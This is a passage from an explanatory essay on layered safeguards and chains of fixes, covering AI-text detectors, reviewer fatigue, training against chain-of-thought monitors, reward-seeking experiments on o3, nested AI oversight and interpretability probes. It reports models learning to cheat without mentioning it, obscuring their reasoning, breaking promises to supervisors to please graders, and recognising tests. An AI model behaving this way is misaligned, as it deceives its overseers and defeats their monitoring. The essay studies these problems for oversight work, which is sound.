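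The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it is weak evidence about real guards because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strength of each effect. The result for shirking, for example, depends on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls towards zero, however many colleagues the guard has.

### Whether people check less behind a machine

The experimental evidence of shirking is stronger when one of the layers is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot was right for most of the session and then missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those checking after the robot found 3.3.

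Both groups searched nearly all of every board and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect that people checking after the robot paid less attention, which a manager could not detect from the time they spent. The robot missed 5.2% of all defects, and the people checking after it missed 34% of those, so the second check still reduced the share missed to about 1.8%. If they had been as alert as people working alone, it would have been about 0.8%.

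This loss of effort seems to depend on the partner's reliability. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier studies did not find it in people working after a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner could even make people try harder. People may therefore be least prepared to catch the rare misses of a very good monitor.

People may also notice a machine's mistake and not correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. The label made little difference when the grade was too generous, but teachers were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought it came from AI. Teachers who were younger,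 had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge it, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The experiment did not involve AI-text detectors, but a false accusation is also a harsh error. Requiring a teacher to review every flag may therefore protect honest students less than it appears to.

People who supervise AI agents may stop reading approval requests when they get too many, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval fatigue. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, so some of the checking has changed form instead of disappearing. In the mathematical model of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more actions to a tiring reviewer eventually makes the system less safe. This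 supports limiting the number of alarms, but the result depends on an assumption about how people tire, so it can't be used to find the limit for a real reviewer.

How a monitor presents its findings also affects the person checking them. In experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its full output, including its verdict. When they saw only the evidence it had found, they were no less accurate than people without help on the claims the assistant had misjudged.

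### When another layer helps

An organisation should choose a new layer that fails for different reasons than its existing layers do. A university with one style detector may gain little from buying another, but asking students to explain their essays tests something other than style. A company with an AI judge may gain more from adding fixed rules than from adding a second judge. To check whether its layers share failures, an organisation can run them all on the same harmful cases, including some from people trying to evade them, and count the cases that every layer misses.

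The extra false alarms also have to be tolerable. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, almost all harmless, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm. One layer with a 2% false positive rate creates nearly seven hours of work a day. Three such layers, any of which can raise an alarm, create almost 20 hours. A single reviewer working the same seven hours would have about 40 seconds for each alarm.

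Finally, someone must be responsible for acting on each alarm. In six experiments with 1,370 participants, Le and Kunz found that a lack of accountability for monitoring was the main reason people left AI output unchecked (*When humans stop thinking*, 2026). Only one of the experiments used service employees, so the size of the effect at work is uncertain. But the company can easily name one person for each alarm and give them the authority to stop the system. If it sends the same alarm to three people without saying who must act, each may assume another is dealing with it.

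## Safeguards inside AI training and the question of who checks the checker

A monitor on a finished model can stop a harmful action without changing the model. Developers also use automated judges during training, where their verdicts shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a safeguard affects the score, training pushes the model towards behaviour that passes the safeguard, which may differ from what the safeguard's designers want.

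### Training against a monitor

Suppose a model writes software and a grader rewards any program that passes a set of tests. The model sometimes cheats by writing code that produces the expected answers without solving the problem. The developer therefore adds a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and withholds the reward whenever that reasoning mentions a plan to cheat.

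The figures below are invented. They assume that training makes all rewarded attempts more common in the same proportion until the unrewarded ones disappear.

| Kind of attempt | Before training | After training without the monitor | After training with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and successful | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| Honest but unsuccessful | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheats and mentions it | 20% | 29% | 0% |
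| Cheats without mentioning it | 10% | 14% | 20% |

The monitor reduces cheating, to 20% of attempts instead of 43%. But silent cheating is now twice as common as before training, and the monitor flags none of it. A developer who looked only at the alarms would conclude that the model had stopped cheating. A student has to buy a humanizer to get past a detector, but here the developer's own training process unintentionally teaches the model to get past the monitor.

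*AI safety at the frontier*, a 2025 research digest, summarises real experiments with a similar outcome. Models trained directly against chain-of-thought monitors learned to obscure their reasoning rather than become better aligned.

One precaution is to keep a second monitor out of training. If it caught half of the silent cheating in the example, it would flag about 10% of attempts at the end of training and reveal the problem. This protection weakens if the developer trains several models and keeps the one with the fewest flags, because that choice also favours models whose cheating the second monitor misses.

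Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can judge from the model's output, the change in its average level after one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here, s measures the trait in a given output, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. In the example with the monitor, half of the initial attempts earn a reward. If one step multiplies the probability of rewarded attempts by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8, silent cheating rises from 10% to 12%, a covariance of 0.02. The trait can become more common even if the grader never rewards it directly, as long as it often accompanies rewarded outputs.

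To test this, Soubki and Tan's team trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's hint. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in the influence of wrong hints during training. Since the equation follows from the definitions, the experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of outputs. A developer could use it to watch for unwanted traits during training, but would have to know which traits to measure.

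### Models that aim at the grader

A more general problem arises if a model learns to work out what its grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An AI-controlled boat that gets a high score in a racing game by spinning in circles is hacking its reward, although it has no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results but does the work properly because it expects that a grader would probably catch the fakery.

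As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with the designers' wishes, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

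| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing made the odds of a broken promise about 68 times higher for the later version, but only doubled them for the earlier one. The earlier version broke its promise much more often before reading any documents than either of its copies did after reading them, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's percentage alone.

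The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

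These versions had received no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend varied in strength between tests, and all the tests involved coding, where a model often has clues about how a grader will score it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a similar experiment, carried out during a training course, that did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase reward-seeking, but it does not necessarily do so in every model.

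Reward-seeking would make other safeguards less informative. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to approve may pass every safety test but behave differently when nobody is grading it. If developers punish it for bad behaviour in a test, it may learn only what that test rewards. Højmark and colleagues also show transcripts in which models recognised that researchers were testing for reward-seeking. In one, the model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

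### More varied training and cleaner data

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied situations, including some in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well in every situation.

More varied training might even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts, on theoretical grounds, that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis and suggests that enough variety could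 make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there could earn up to 10,000 rewards. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn at most 100 rewards, but a model could still earn 10,000 by working out what the grader rewards or by doing the tasks honestly and well. The theory doesn't settle which of these two a real model will learn.

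Safeguards on training data have limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) shows that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) shows that adding clean data can make some poisoned data more harmful.

### When an AI monitors an AI

Developers can't test every situation in advance, so they also monitor models in use. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The monitor may make mistakes or have been trained badly, so something has to check it. If a third AI does this, that AI needs to be checked too.

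Researchers have long hoped to use this chain of checkers to oversee increasingly capable AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps train a more capable one. Nested oversight applies a similar idea to supervision. People check a somewhat stronger AI, and if they judge it trustworthy, it checks the next one.

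*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. It gives the players Elo scores, the chess ratings in which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven. A model's oversight score rises with its general ability, but only within a range. Below that range the model is too weak to play the game usefully, and above it further ability makes no difference.

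The researchers checked their model on a version of the game Nim, then applied it to the party game Mafia, debates, code with hidden backdoors and a war game. The estimated success rate of nested oversight varied greatly by task. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, it was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the war game. The researchers also calculated how many levels of oversight give the best chance of success, which is not always the largest number possible.

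A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the strongest AI is 800 Elo points above its human overseers, who can divide the gap into n equal steps. Checking may be easier than deceiving, which gives the overseer a bonus of b points at every step. The chance that one step succeeds is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − b)/400)),

and all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, if their outcomes are independent.

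| Steps | No bonus for the overseer | Bonus of 400 points | Bonus of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

When checking is easier than deceiving, using a ladder of AI overseers with smaller steps between them helps up to a point, because each overseer faces a less difficult opponent. Beyond that point, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. When checking is as hard as deceiving, the overseer is always the weaker player, and every added step makes oversight more likely to fail.

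Even the best result in the table leaves a 12% chance of failure. If one step fails, people may trust a model they shouldn't, and that model will then supervise the next. Nested oversight is therefore riskier than the layered safeguards of the previous section, where a second layer can catch what the first missed.

### What can end the regress

A chain of checkers can end at a check that is much easier than the work being checked. For example, a person who couldn't find a mathematical proof can run a small, well-tested program that verifies every line. People have to check the program too, but only once, and it is far simpler than the AI that found the proof.

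Debate is meant to extend this advantage to arguments that no program can verify. Two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Suppose one presents an argument with 1,000 steps and the other says it contains an error. The critic can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about ten rounds the judge need only examine one step. This works only if the critic can locate the error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work that gives guarantees for some forms of debate, and later work on when debate stays reliable even if an argument's flaws are obscured. The guarantees hold only under the theory's assumptions.

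If two monitors make independent errors, they may miss the same problem so rarely that a developer can accept the risk without adding an endless series of checkers. But AI models often make the same mistakes, so a developer would have to measure how often its own monitors fail together.

Sometimes a person can verify the last step directly. For example, a company's staff can choose 300 harmful actions and slip them into an AI monitor's workload. If the monitor catches them all, its true miss rate on actions like these is probably below 1%, since a monitor with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. The staff don't have to be better at monitoring than the AI because they already know which actions they planted. But the test provides little evidence about harmful actions that nobody thought to include, and it works less well if the monitor can tell which cases are tests.

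*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting what an AI overseer may decide. The overseer learns from a responsible person's past decisions and can deny or narrow another agent's request, but it cannot approve one. Its mistakes can therefore block useful work but cannot authorise a harmful act. The overseer can also propose a permanent rule for requests that the person regularly approves. Once she accepts the rule, those requests no longer come to her, so an overly broad rule could let many harmful acts through.

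### Monitoring a model's internal activity

Much AI monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this reasoning a promising but imperfect source of evidence, and one that developers' own choices could destroy. Signs of such a decline had appeared by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

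Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes, like the one that screens requests for Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier, can detect reward hacking from activations in real time. Such a probe could catch a model that cheats without mentioning it, as in the example at the start of this section.

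*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of a model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

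This tool again raises the question of who checks the checker. Both of its parts start as copies of the model they examine, so they may share its weaknesses. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction without directly rewarding a truthful description. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, which is reasonable in an audit that lasts days but much harder for a monitor that has to stop an action within seconds.

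Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

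Finding a suspicious pattern is also easier than showing that none exists. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception. Even if they understood 99.9% of it, the deception could be in the rest. An interpretability monitor therefore provides better evidence when it raises an alarm than when it doesn't.

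Developers may be tempted to use these monitors as graders too. Training would then favour models whose misbehaviour the probes miss, just as training against a chain-of-thought monitor favours models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Activations may be harder to disguise than written reasoning, but a developer who needs the probes as evidence has good reason to keep them out of training.

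### Whether a well-behaved model makes a system safe

All these checks concern the model. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) accepts that such safeguards are necessary but denies that they are enough to make a system safe. The fallacy is the belief that a system is safe because its developers have put a conscience into its most visible component, the model.

Singhal's argument depends on distinguishing safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society decides what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy, and the policy's owner decides what it permits. A gun in a locked safe is secure because no unauthorised person can use it, but people's safety from guns also depends on laws, training and the conduct of gun owners.

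Singhal argues that, by this standard, AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly about security. A company chooses which dangers to track, sets the thresholds for acting and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A model can refuse a request it recognises as harmful, but it can't verify how a customer or other software will use its output. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one bad training decision can affect every customer at once.

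Singhal thinks blaming the model makes this worse. The model's judgement comes from people, who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for its safeguards. If a company reports that a model "went rogue", it is likely to add another safeguard to the model and leave those people's decisions unexamined. Each new safeguard also complicates the system and can create new ways for accidents to happen. The company could keep adding fixes without ever correcting the original mistake. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions, as well as what the model did.

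Developers can reply that their frameworks already cover more than the model. They assess risks in deployment, assign responsibility within the company and apply safeguards from training to use. Anthropic attributed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests to a failure of operational security as well as to its models. A developer also controls its model more directly than it controls its customers, so the model is a sensible place to start.

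Singhal accepts the model as a starting point but objects to letting the developer decide which remaining risks are acceptable. This objection is the stronger part of the argument, because a company that profits from releasing an AI model has an interest in finding its own safeguards sufficient, however carefully its staff work. The claim that the frameworks are "security" rather than "safety" is partly about words, since a safeguard that prevents a disaster is valuable under either name, and Singhal leaves open how well the safeguards work.

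Outside reviewers can reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough independence and information. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could check its reasoning but had no independent evidence to check its facts. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects its future reviews to have different terms.

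## A simple model of when a chain of fixes settles

In the previous section, Singhal worried that an AI company could keep adding safeguards without ever correcting its original mistake. Whether such a chain of fixes reduces total harm depends on how much harm each fix removes and how much new harm it creates. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this, though real chains violate several of its assumptions.

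### The harm left after each fix

Let H be the original harm, measured in a unit that applies to every harm in the chain. Each fix removes a share a of the harm it targets and creates new harm equal to a share r of the targeted harm. The next fix targets that new harm, with the same a and r.

The first fix leaves (1 − a)H of the original harm and creates rH of new harm. The second fix targets the rH, leaves (1 − a)rH of it and creates r²H. After n fixes, the total harm is

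(1 − a)H(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) + rⁿH.

The last term is the newest harm, which no fix has addressed yet, and everything before it is what the fixes failed to remove. If r is below 1, the newest harm shrinks towards zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − r), so the total approaches

(1 − a)H / (1 − r).

The chain therefore converges if r is below 1. But it leaves less harm than doing nothing only if this limit is below H, which requires r to be below a. If r is between a and 1, the chain settles, but with more harm than it started with. The table shows all three outcomes for H = 100 and a = 0.8.

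| r | After 1 fix | After 2 fixes | After 3 fixes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 35 | 30.5 | 28.6 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 119 | 127.1 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 130 | 163 | 199.3 | Grows without limit |

Each fix changes the total by (r − a) times the harm it targets. Every fix therefore helps if r is below a and makes things worse if r is above a. With r = 0.9, it is best to make no fixes.

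Even so, everyone in the chain with r = 0.9 could report success. The first fix removes 80 of 100 units, the second 72 of 90 and the third 64.8 of 81. Together they remove 216.8 units, more than twice the original harm, but they create 243.9. If a different office runs each fix and counts only the harm it targets, nobody will notice that the total has risen.

### When another fix costs too much

Fixes also take money and staff time. Suppose each one costs the equivalent of 4 units of harm. With r = 0.3, the first four fixes reduce the total harm by 50, 15, 4.5 and 1.35 units. The third is just worth its cost and the fourth is not, so the chain should stop after the third. Harm and costs then add up to 42.5, compared with 43 after two fixes and about 45 after four.

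More generally, a fix is worth making only if it targets more than 4/(a − r) units of harm, which is 8 in this example. The third fix targets 9 units, but a fourth would target only 2.7, so stopping after the third means knowingly leaving those side effects alone.

Redesigning the first fix can achieve more than adding another at the end. If a better design still removed 80 units but created only 10 instead of 30, two fixes would be enough, and harm and costs would total 33. The redesign would be worth up to 9.5 units, which supports Wiener's preference for risk-superior options over long chains of treatments.

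### Several side effects and different victims

One fix often has several side effects, as when surgery caused both pain and infection. r is the combined size of a fix's side effects relative to the harm it targets. If every fix has three side effects, each 40% as large as the harm it targets, r is 1.2 and the chain grows without limit, even though each new harm is less than half the size of the one before it.

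More side effects also require more fixes. If r is 0.3, split equally among three side effects, the second round takes three fixes and costs 12 units instead of 4. A third round would need nine fixes, each aimed at one unit of harm, so it would not be worth making.

The side benefits that Rascoff and Revesz want analysts to count reduce the total harm but not the new harm that the next fix has to address. So a fix with large side benefits can be worthwhile even if r is above a.

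The model also adds up harms of different kinds, which requires a judgement about how they compare. Suppose the 30 units of new harm in the chain with r = 0.3 are false accusations, and the university decides that each is three times as bad as it had assumed. The first fix now creates 90 units and raises the total to 110. If the second fix works as before, it removes 72 of those units and creates 27, which brings the total down to 65. So when r varies along the chain, a first fix that does more harm than good can still start a worthwhile chain, provided the university actually carries out the second fix.

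A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. According to 1997 figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives in the United States and killed 32 children. If every death counts equally, the airbags did far more good than harm. Someone who gave a child's death more than about five times the weight of an adult's would conclude the opposite. Wiener thought the difference between the two groups mattered, because the children had no choice or political voice, while many of the adults saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt.

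Both the harm and people's understanding of it can change after a fix. Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray (2012), in *Types of risk transformation*, studied a group of flame retardants and argued that risks typically change from one kind to another rather than disappear. An estimate of r may therefore need revising years later, even if the product hasn't changed.

### Fixes that wear out

The model assumes that a fix keeps working, but people learn to evade safeguards. Suppose the 100 units are the harm from cheating each year. A detector removes 80 of them in its first year, but evasion reduces its effect by a quarter every year, to 60, 45, 34 and then 25 units. The detector itself doesn't change, and it still causes 30 units of harm a year through false accusations. By the fifth year it causes more harm than it prevents.

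If an annual update costing 4 units restores the detector's full effect, the update is clearly worth buying. The yearly harm then stays at 50 units, plus 4 for the update. This chain settles in the sense that the yearly harm stops rising, but the university has to keep updating the detector and checking that the updates still work.

Updates may also come too late. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that the people and organisations under a rule adapt to it, so a measure that would have succeeded early may fail once their habits and structures are set. A university might have found it easier to change its assignments before the student market for humanizers was well developed.

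### Later side effects and the stopping problem

Wiener described the effects of regulation as a series in which each term stands for the next round of side effects. The chain model is a special case with a constant r, so its terms shrink steadily whenever r is below 1. But Wiener warned that in a world of closely connected systems, a later effect may be larger than the second, the third or even the first.

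Suppose the first two fixes have an r of 0.3, as before, but the third creates 180 units of harm while addressing a problem of 9 units. Total harm falls from 100 to 50 and then 35, but jumps to about 208 after the third fix. An analyst who studied only the first two fixes would have recommended continuing.

This could happen if a fix is harmless when one organisation uses it but dangerous when many do. For example, a fund might protect itself by automatically selling shares when prices fall. If hundreds of funds use the same rule, their sales could turn a small fall into a crash. *From Risks to Second-order Dangers in Financial Markets* (Holzer and Millo, 2004) examines such unintended consequences of risk-management systems.

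An agency can't know how much a side effect matters until it has studied it, so it has no easy way to decide where to stop. Wiener also thought the cost of the research provided no natural stopping point, because a small side effect can be harder to investigate than a large one.

An invented example shows how an agency could follow his advice to estimate a study's value before doing it. Suppose a fix would bring a net gain of 15 units, not counting one unexamined side effect that has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise causes none. If the agency goes ahead without a study, it can expect a gain of 15 − 10 = 5 units. A study that reliably showed whether the side effect was harmful would let the agency drop the fix if it was, which raises the expected gain to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 units. The study is therefore worth up to 13.5 − 5 = 8.5 units.

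If the chance of serious harm is 1%, the same calculation makes the study worth only 0.85 units. If the study costs 4 units, the agency's decision depends on whether the chance is nearer 10% or 1%, and it may need some research to find out.

Working out how much to study also takes time. The agency could ask how much effort to put into that calculation, then how much to put into answering that question, and so on. Wiener concluded that this regress has no exact mathematical solution. He cited the economist John Conlisk's suggestion of counting the effort of studying the original decision but ignoring the effort of working out how much to study.

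Wiener pointed out that people face the same problem when they decide whether to buy something or keep comparing prices, and they manage by using judgement. He suggested that agencies analyse risks in stages and check whether their early guesses about side effects were right. An agency whose quick guesses had usually been close could stop analysing sooner, though a good record on ordinary side effects would be little evidence that it could predict a rare and very large one.

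### The "fixes that fail" pattern

System dynamics, a field that simulates how quantities build up and affect one another, has a similar idea called "fixes that fail". A fix's side effects bring back the original problem after a delay, and people apply the same fix again, often more forcefully. The chain model differs in that each fix creates a new harm that needs a different fix.

In The Systems Thinker's *Fixes that Fail*, Daniel Kim describes someone who covers a cash shortage with a credit card. The interest makes next month's shortage larger, so the person borrows more. Organisations can miss this pattern because the harm is delayed. A manager who makes a problem disappear may be promoted before it returns, and the successor gets the blame. Kim recommends reviewing results over at least three or four times the delay. If complaints about a safeguard usually take six months to surface,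 the review period would be at least 18 months.

Another article in the magazine, also called *Fixes That Fail*, describes a chip manufacturer that rushes one customer's late order through the factory. This disrupts production and delays other orders, so more customers demand the same treatment. The article says that solving one problem today and creating one tomorrow might be tolerable. In the chain model, this corresponds to r = 1, and it is tolerable only if each fix completely removes its target. If each fix leaves 20% of its target, the total grows by 20 units every time.

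Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson turned the pattern into equations in *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*. The problem in their model starts at 100 units, and the fix removes a quarter of what remains each period. After a short delay, 88% of the amount fixed turns into unintended consequences. These fade by 10% per period but add to the problem once they exceed 20 units. The problem shrinks at first, then returns and keeps growing. A stronger fix speeds up the initial improvement, but Dowling and colleagues conclude that it still fails in the long run.

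That conclusion depends on the 88% figure. If only 25% of the amount fixed turned into unintended consequences and the other settings stayed the same, those consequences would never reach 20 units and the problem would fade. The simulation shows how a fix can defeat itself, but it doesn't show that most fixes do. As in the chain model, someone has to measure how much new harm a real fix creates to know whether it would.

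### Chains measured in software

Software engineers have some of the best data on chains of fixes because they record each bug and repair. In one of their models, from *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019), progress depends on p − r, where p is the probability that a repair removes a fault and r is the probability that it introduces one. This corresponds to a − r in the chain model.

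Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for repairs to the Linux operating system that broke something else. They studied 1,579 regression bugs, in which a change to the code breaks a feature that used to work. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed such bugs, 60 (about 4%) introduced another. The longest chains contained only three bugs. In 71% of the chains, the first bug was the hardest to fix, so the later terms were usually no larger than the first.

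The chains were short, but in one version of Linux, a bug in a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one, and the chains accounted for 43.6% of the time spent fixing regression bugs. A developer working on one chain wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Counting new problems can therefore make r look too small if each one takes unusually long to fix.

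The 4% also leaves out new bugs that were not regressions and any that nobody traced to a repair. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined repairs to released versions of four operating systems and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect. This range is not a direct estimate of r, because an incorrect repair can leave part of the old bug in place without adding a new one. More than a quarter of the incorrect repairs came from developers who had never worked on the files involved, which suggests that r depends partly on who makes the fix.

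AI coding agents also make some programs worse when they try to fix bugs. In a test reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the agent Qwen Code improved the program in 125 of 396 attempted repairs, made no difference in 230 and broke something else in 41. Two other agents, Claude Code and Codex, did better.

*TDAD* (2026) describes a safeguard against such breakages that shows an agent which of a program's tests a change might affect. In one experiment, the agent more often submitted no repair when the risk looked high. The share of empty repairs rose from 14% to 26%, and the share of bugs solved fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. In a smaller experiment with another model and a different setup, the safeguard raised the share of bugs solved from 24% to 32%. Its side effect was harmful in one setting and helpful in the other, so an estimate of r from one product may not apply to another.

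### Measuring a and r for an AI safeguard

A university could estimate a and r for an essay detector by using it in a randomly chosen half of its courses. To estimate how much cheating remained, it could question a random sample of students in both groups about their essays. An independent panel could look for wrongful findings by re-examining misconduct cases with the students' drafts. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

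| Per 10,000 essays | Courses without the detector | Courses with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 600 |
| Honest students found guilty | 10 | 30 |

The detector prevents 400 of 1,000 cases of cheating, so a is 0.4. It also adds 20 wrongful findings. If the university considers one wrongful finding as bad as ten AI-written essays, the new harm equals that of 200 essays and r is 0.2, so the detector does more good than harm. If one wrongful finding is as bad as 20 essays, r is 0.4 and the detector makes no difference overall. If it is as bad as 30, r is 0.6 and the detector does more harm than good. An experiment can measure both counts, but the university has to decide how to weigh them.

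The university can measure the cost of the detector from licence fees and staff hours. It could find out how quickly *a* falls by repeating the experiment every year and testing the detector on the output of new humanizers. It would also have to measure the side effects of its next fix, because a recording tool or an appeals process may not have the same *r* as the detector.

Some side effects are much easier to measure than others. Rascoff and Revesz classify them by how directly they follow from a rule. A false accusation follows directly from a detector's flag. It is harder to tell whether students have switched to another way of cheating, or whether teachers have become less careful because they trust the software. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that constraints can push risks into areas where monitoring is weaker. If so, the measured r will tend to be too low, and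 the measured a may be too high because some of the cheating that seems to have stopped has only moved to those areas.

Experiments like this are much less useful for safeguards against rare disasters. An AI company can't switch off its biological-weapons classifier for half its users and count the attacks. It can have experts review a sample of blocked requests to estimate the harm from wrong blocks, and it can test how many planted attacks the classifier catches. But r is the new harm divided by the harm the safeguard targets, and nobody can measure the targeted harm for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose wrong blocks do $1 million of damage a year and the classifier would prevent 80% of the expected harm from attacks. If that expected harm is $10 million a year, r is 0.1 and the classifier prevents far more harm than it causes. If it is $1 million, r is 1 and the classifier causes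 more harm than it prevents.

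## How actual chains of fixes have ended

An experiment like the one proposed for the essay detector would measure one fix over a year or two, but some older safeguards have records covering decades. Britain stopped requiring smallpox vaccination, and carmakers redesigned the airbag. Email providers constantly update their spam filters, and refrigerator makers keep replacing one gas with another. Universities are now withdrawing AI-text detectors and redesigning their assessments, though they have published very little about the results.

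### Smallpox vaccination

Compulsory vaccination in Britain had weakened before it ended in 1948. Parents could claim a conscientious objection from 1898, and by the 1940s fewer than half of infants were vaccinated. Doctors went on offering the vaccine routinely until 1971.

Smallpox was nearly extinct in Britain in 1948 but still common in other countries. In 1962 travellers brought it back, and outbreaks in Bradford and South Wales killed more than 20 people. As an invented example, suppose routine vaccination kills one child a year and prevents outbreaks that would each kill 25 people. If an outbreak would otherwise happen every ten years, vaccination saves 2.5 lives for each death it causes, but if it would happen every 50 years, vaccination causes two deaths for each life it saves. The right time to stop routine vaccination therefore depends on the risk of imported cases as well as the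 number of cases at home.

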